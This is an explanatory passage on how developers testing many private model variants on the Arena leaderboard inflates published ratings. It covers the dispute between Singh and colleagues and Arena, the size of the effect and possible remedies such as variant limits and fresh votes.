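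In a direct test, two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B submitted under different names scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it does not answer the objection, because picking the highest-scoring variant turns ordinary noise into an inflated rating. The intervals extended about 21 points in each direction, which implies a standard error of about 11 points. With that much error, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 20 points too high on average.

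The two sides disagreed more about the likely size of the effect. In one passage, Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and in another, about 50 points from testing 20. Arena objected that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the scores vary. In its own simulation, based on real votes, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

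Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that a simulation should separate luck from real differences between variants, since part of a benchmark's purpose is to find the better version. The 38-point gap between the two versions of Aya-Vision-32B may include a real difference in quality, unlike the 17-point gap between the identical copies.

No clone-proof rule removes the gain from luck, because the unpublished variants are not candidates and the published model's results are already inflated when it enters the ranking. An error of 20 rating points makes an even contest look like a 53% win rate, which ranked pairs or Schulze would treat as a real majority.

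Publishing every variant would not fully solve the problem either. Identical models play different games and get slightly different results, so they are not exact clones in the data, and the luckiest one could still finish first. But readers could at least see how many variants the developer had tried. The programmer Simon Willison criticised Arena's first response for not addressing the unpublished scores, which he considered useful information about how well developers were doing.

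Singh and colleagues recommended publishing all scores and limiting each developer to a few variants at a time, such as three. With a standard error of 11 points, the best of three identical variants would score about 9 points too high on average, compared with about 20 for the best of 27. Developers could get around the limit by testing several batches in turn, unless all the scores were public.

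The most direct remedy is to collect new votes after the developer has chosen a variant, because luck in the earlier votes does not carry over to the new ones. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of a model it tested anonymously as "preliminary" until the model has received enough votes after its release. Arena's policy as of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several private variants, and Arena lists only publicly available models. A developer can also withdraw an unreleased model.

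New votes remove the bias completely only if the old ones no longer count. If 3,000 early votes overstate a model's score by 11 points and Arena combines them with 2,000 new ones, the score is still about 7 points too high. Arena excluded earlier votes in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onwards.
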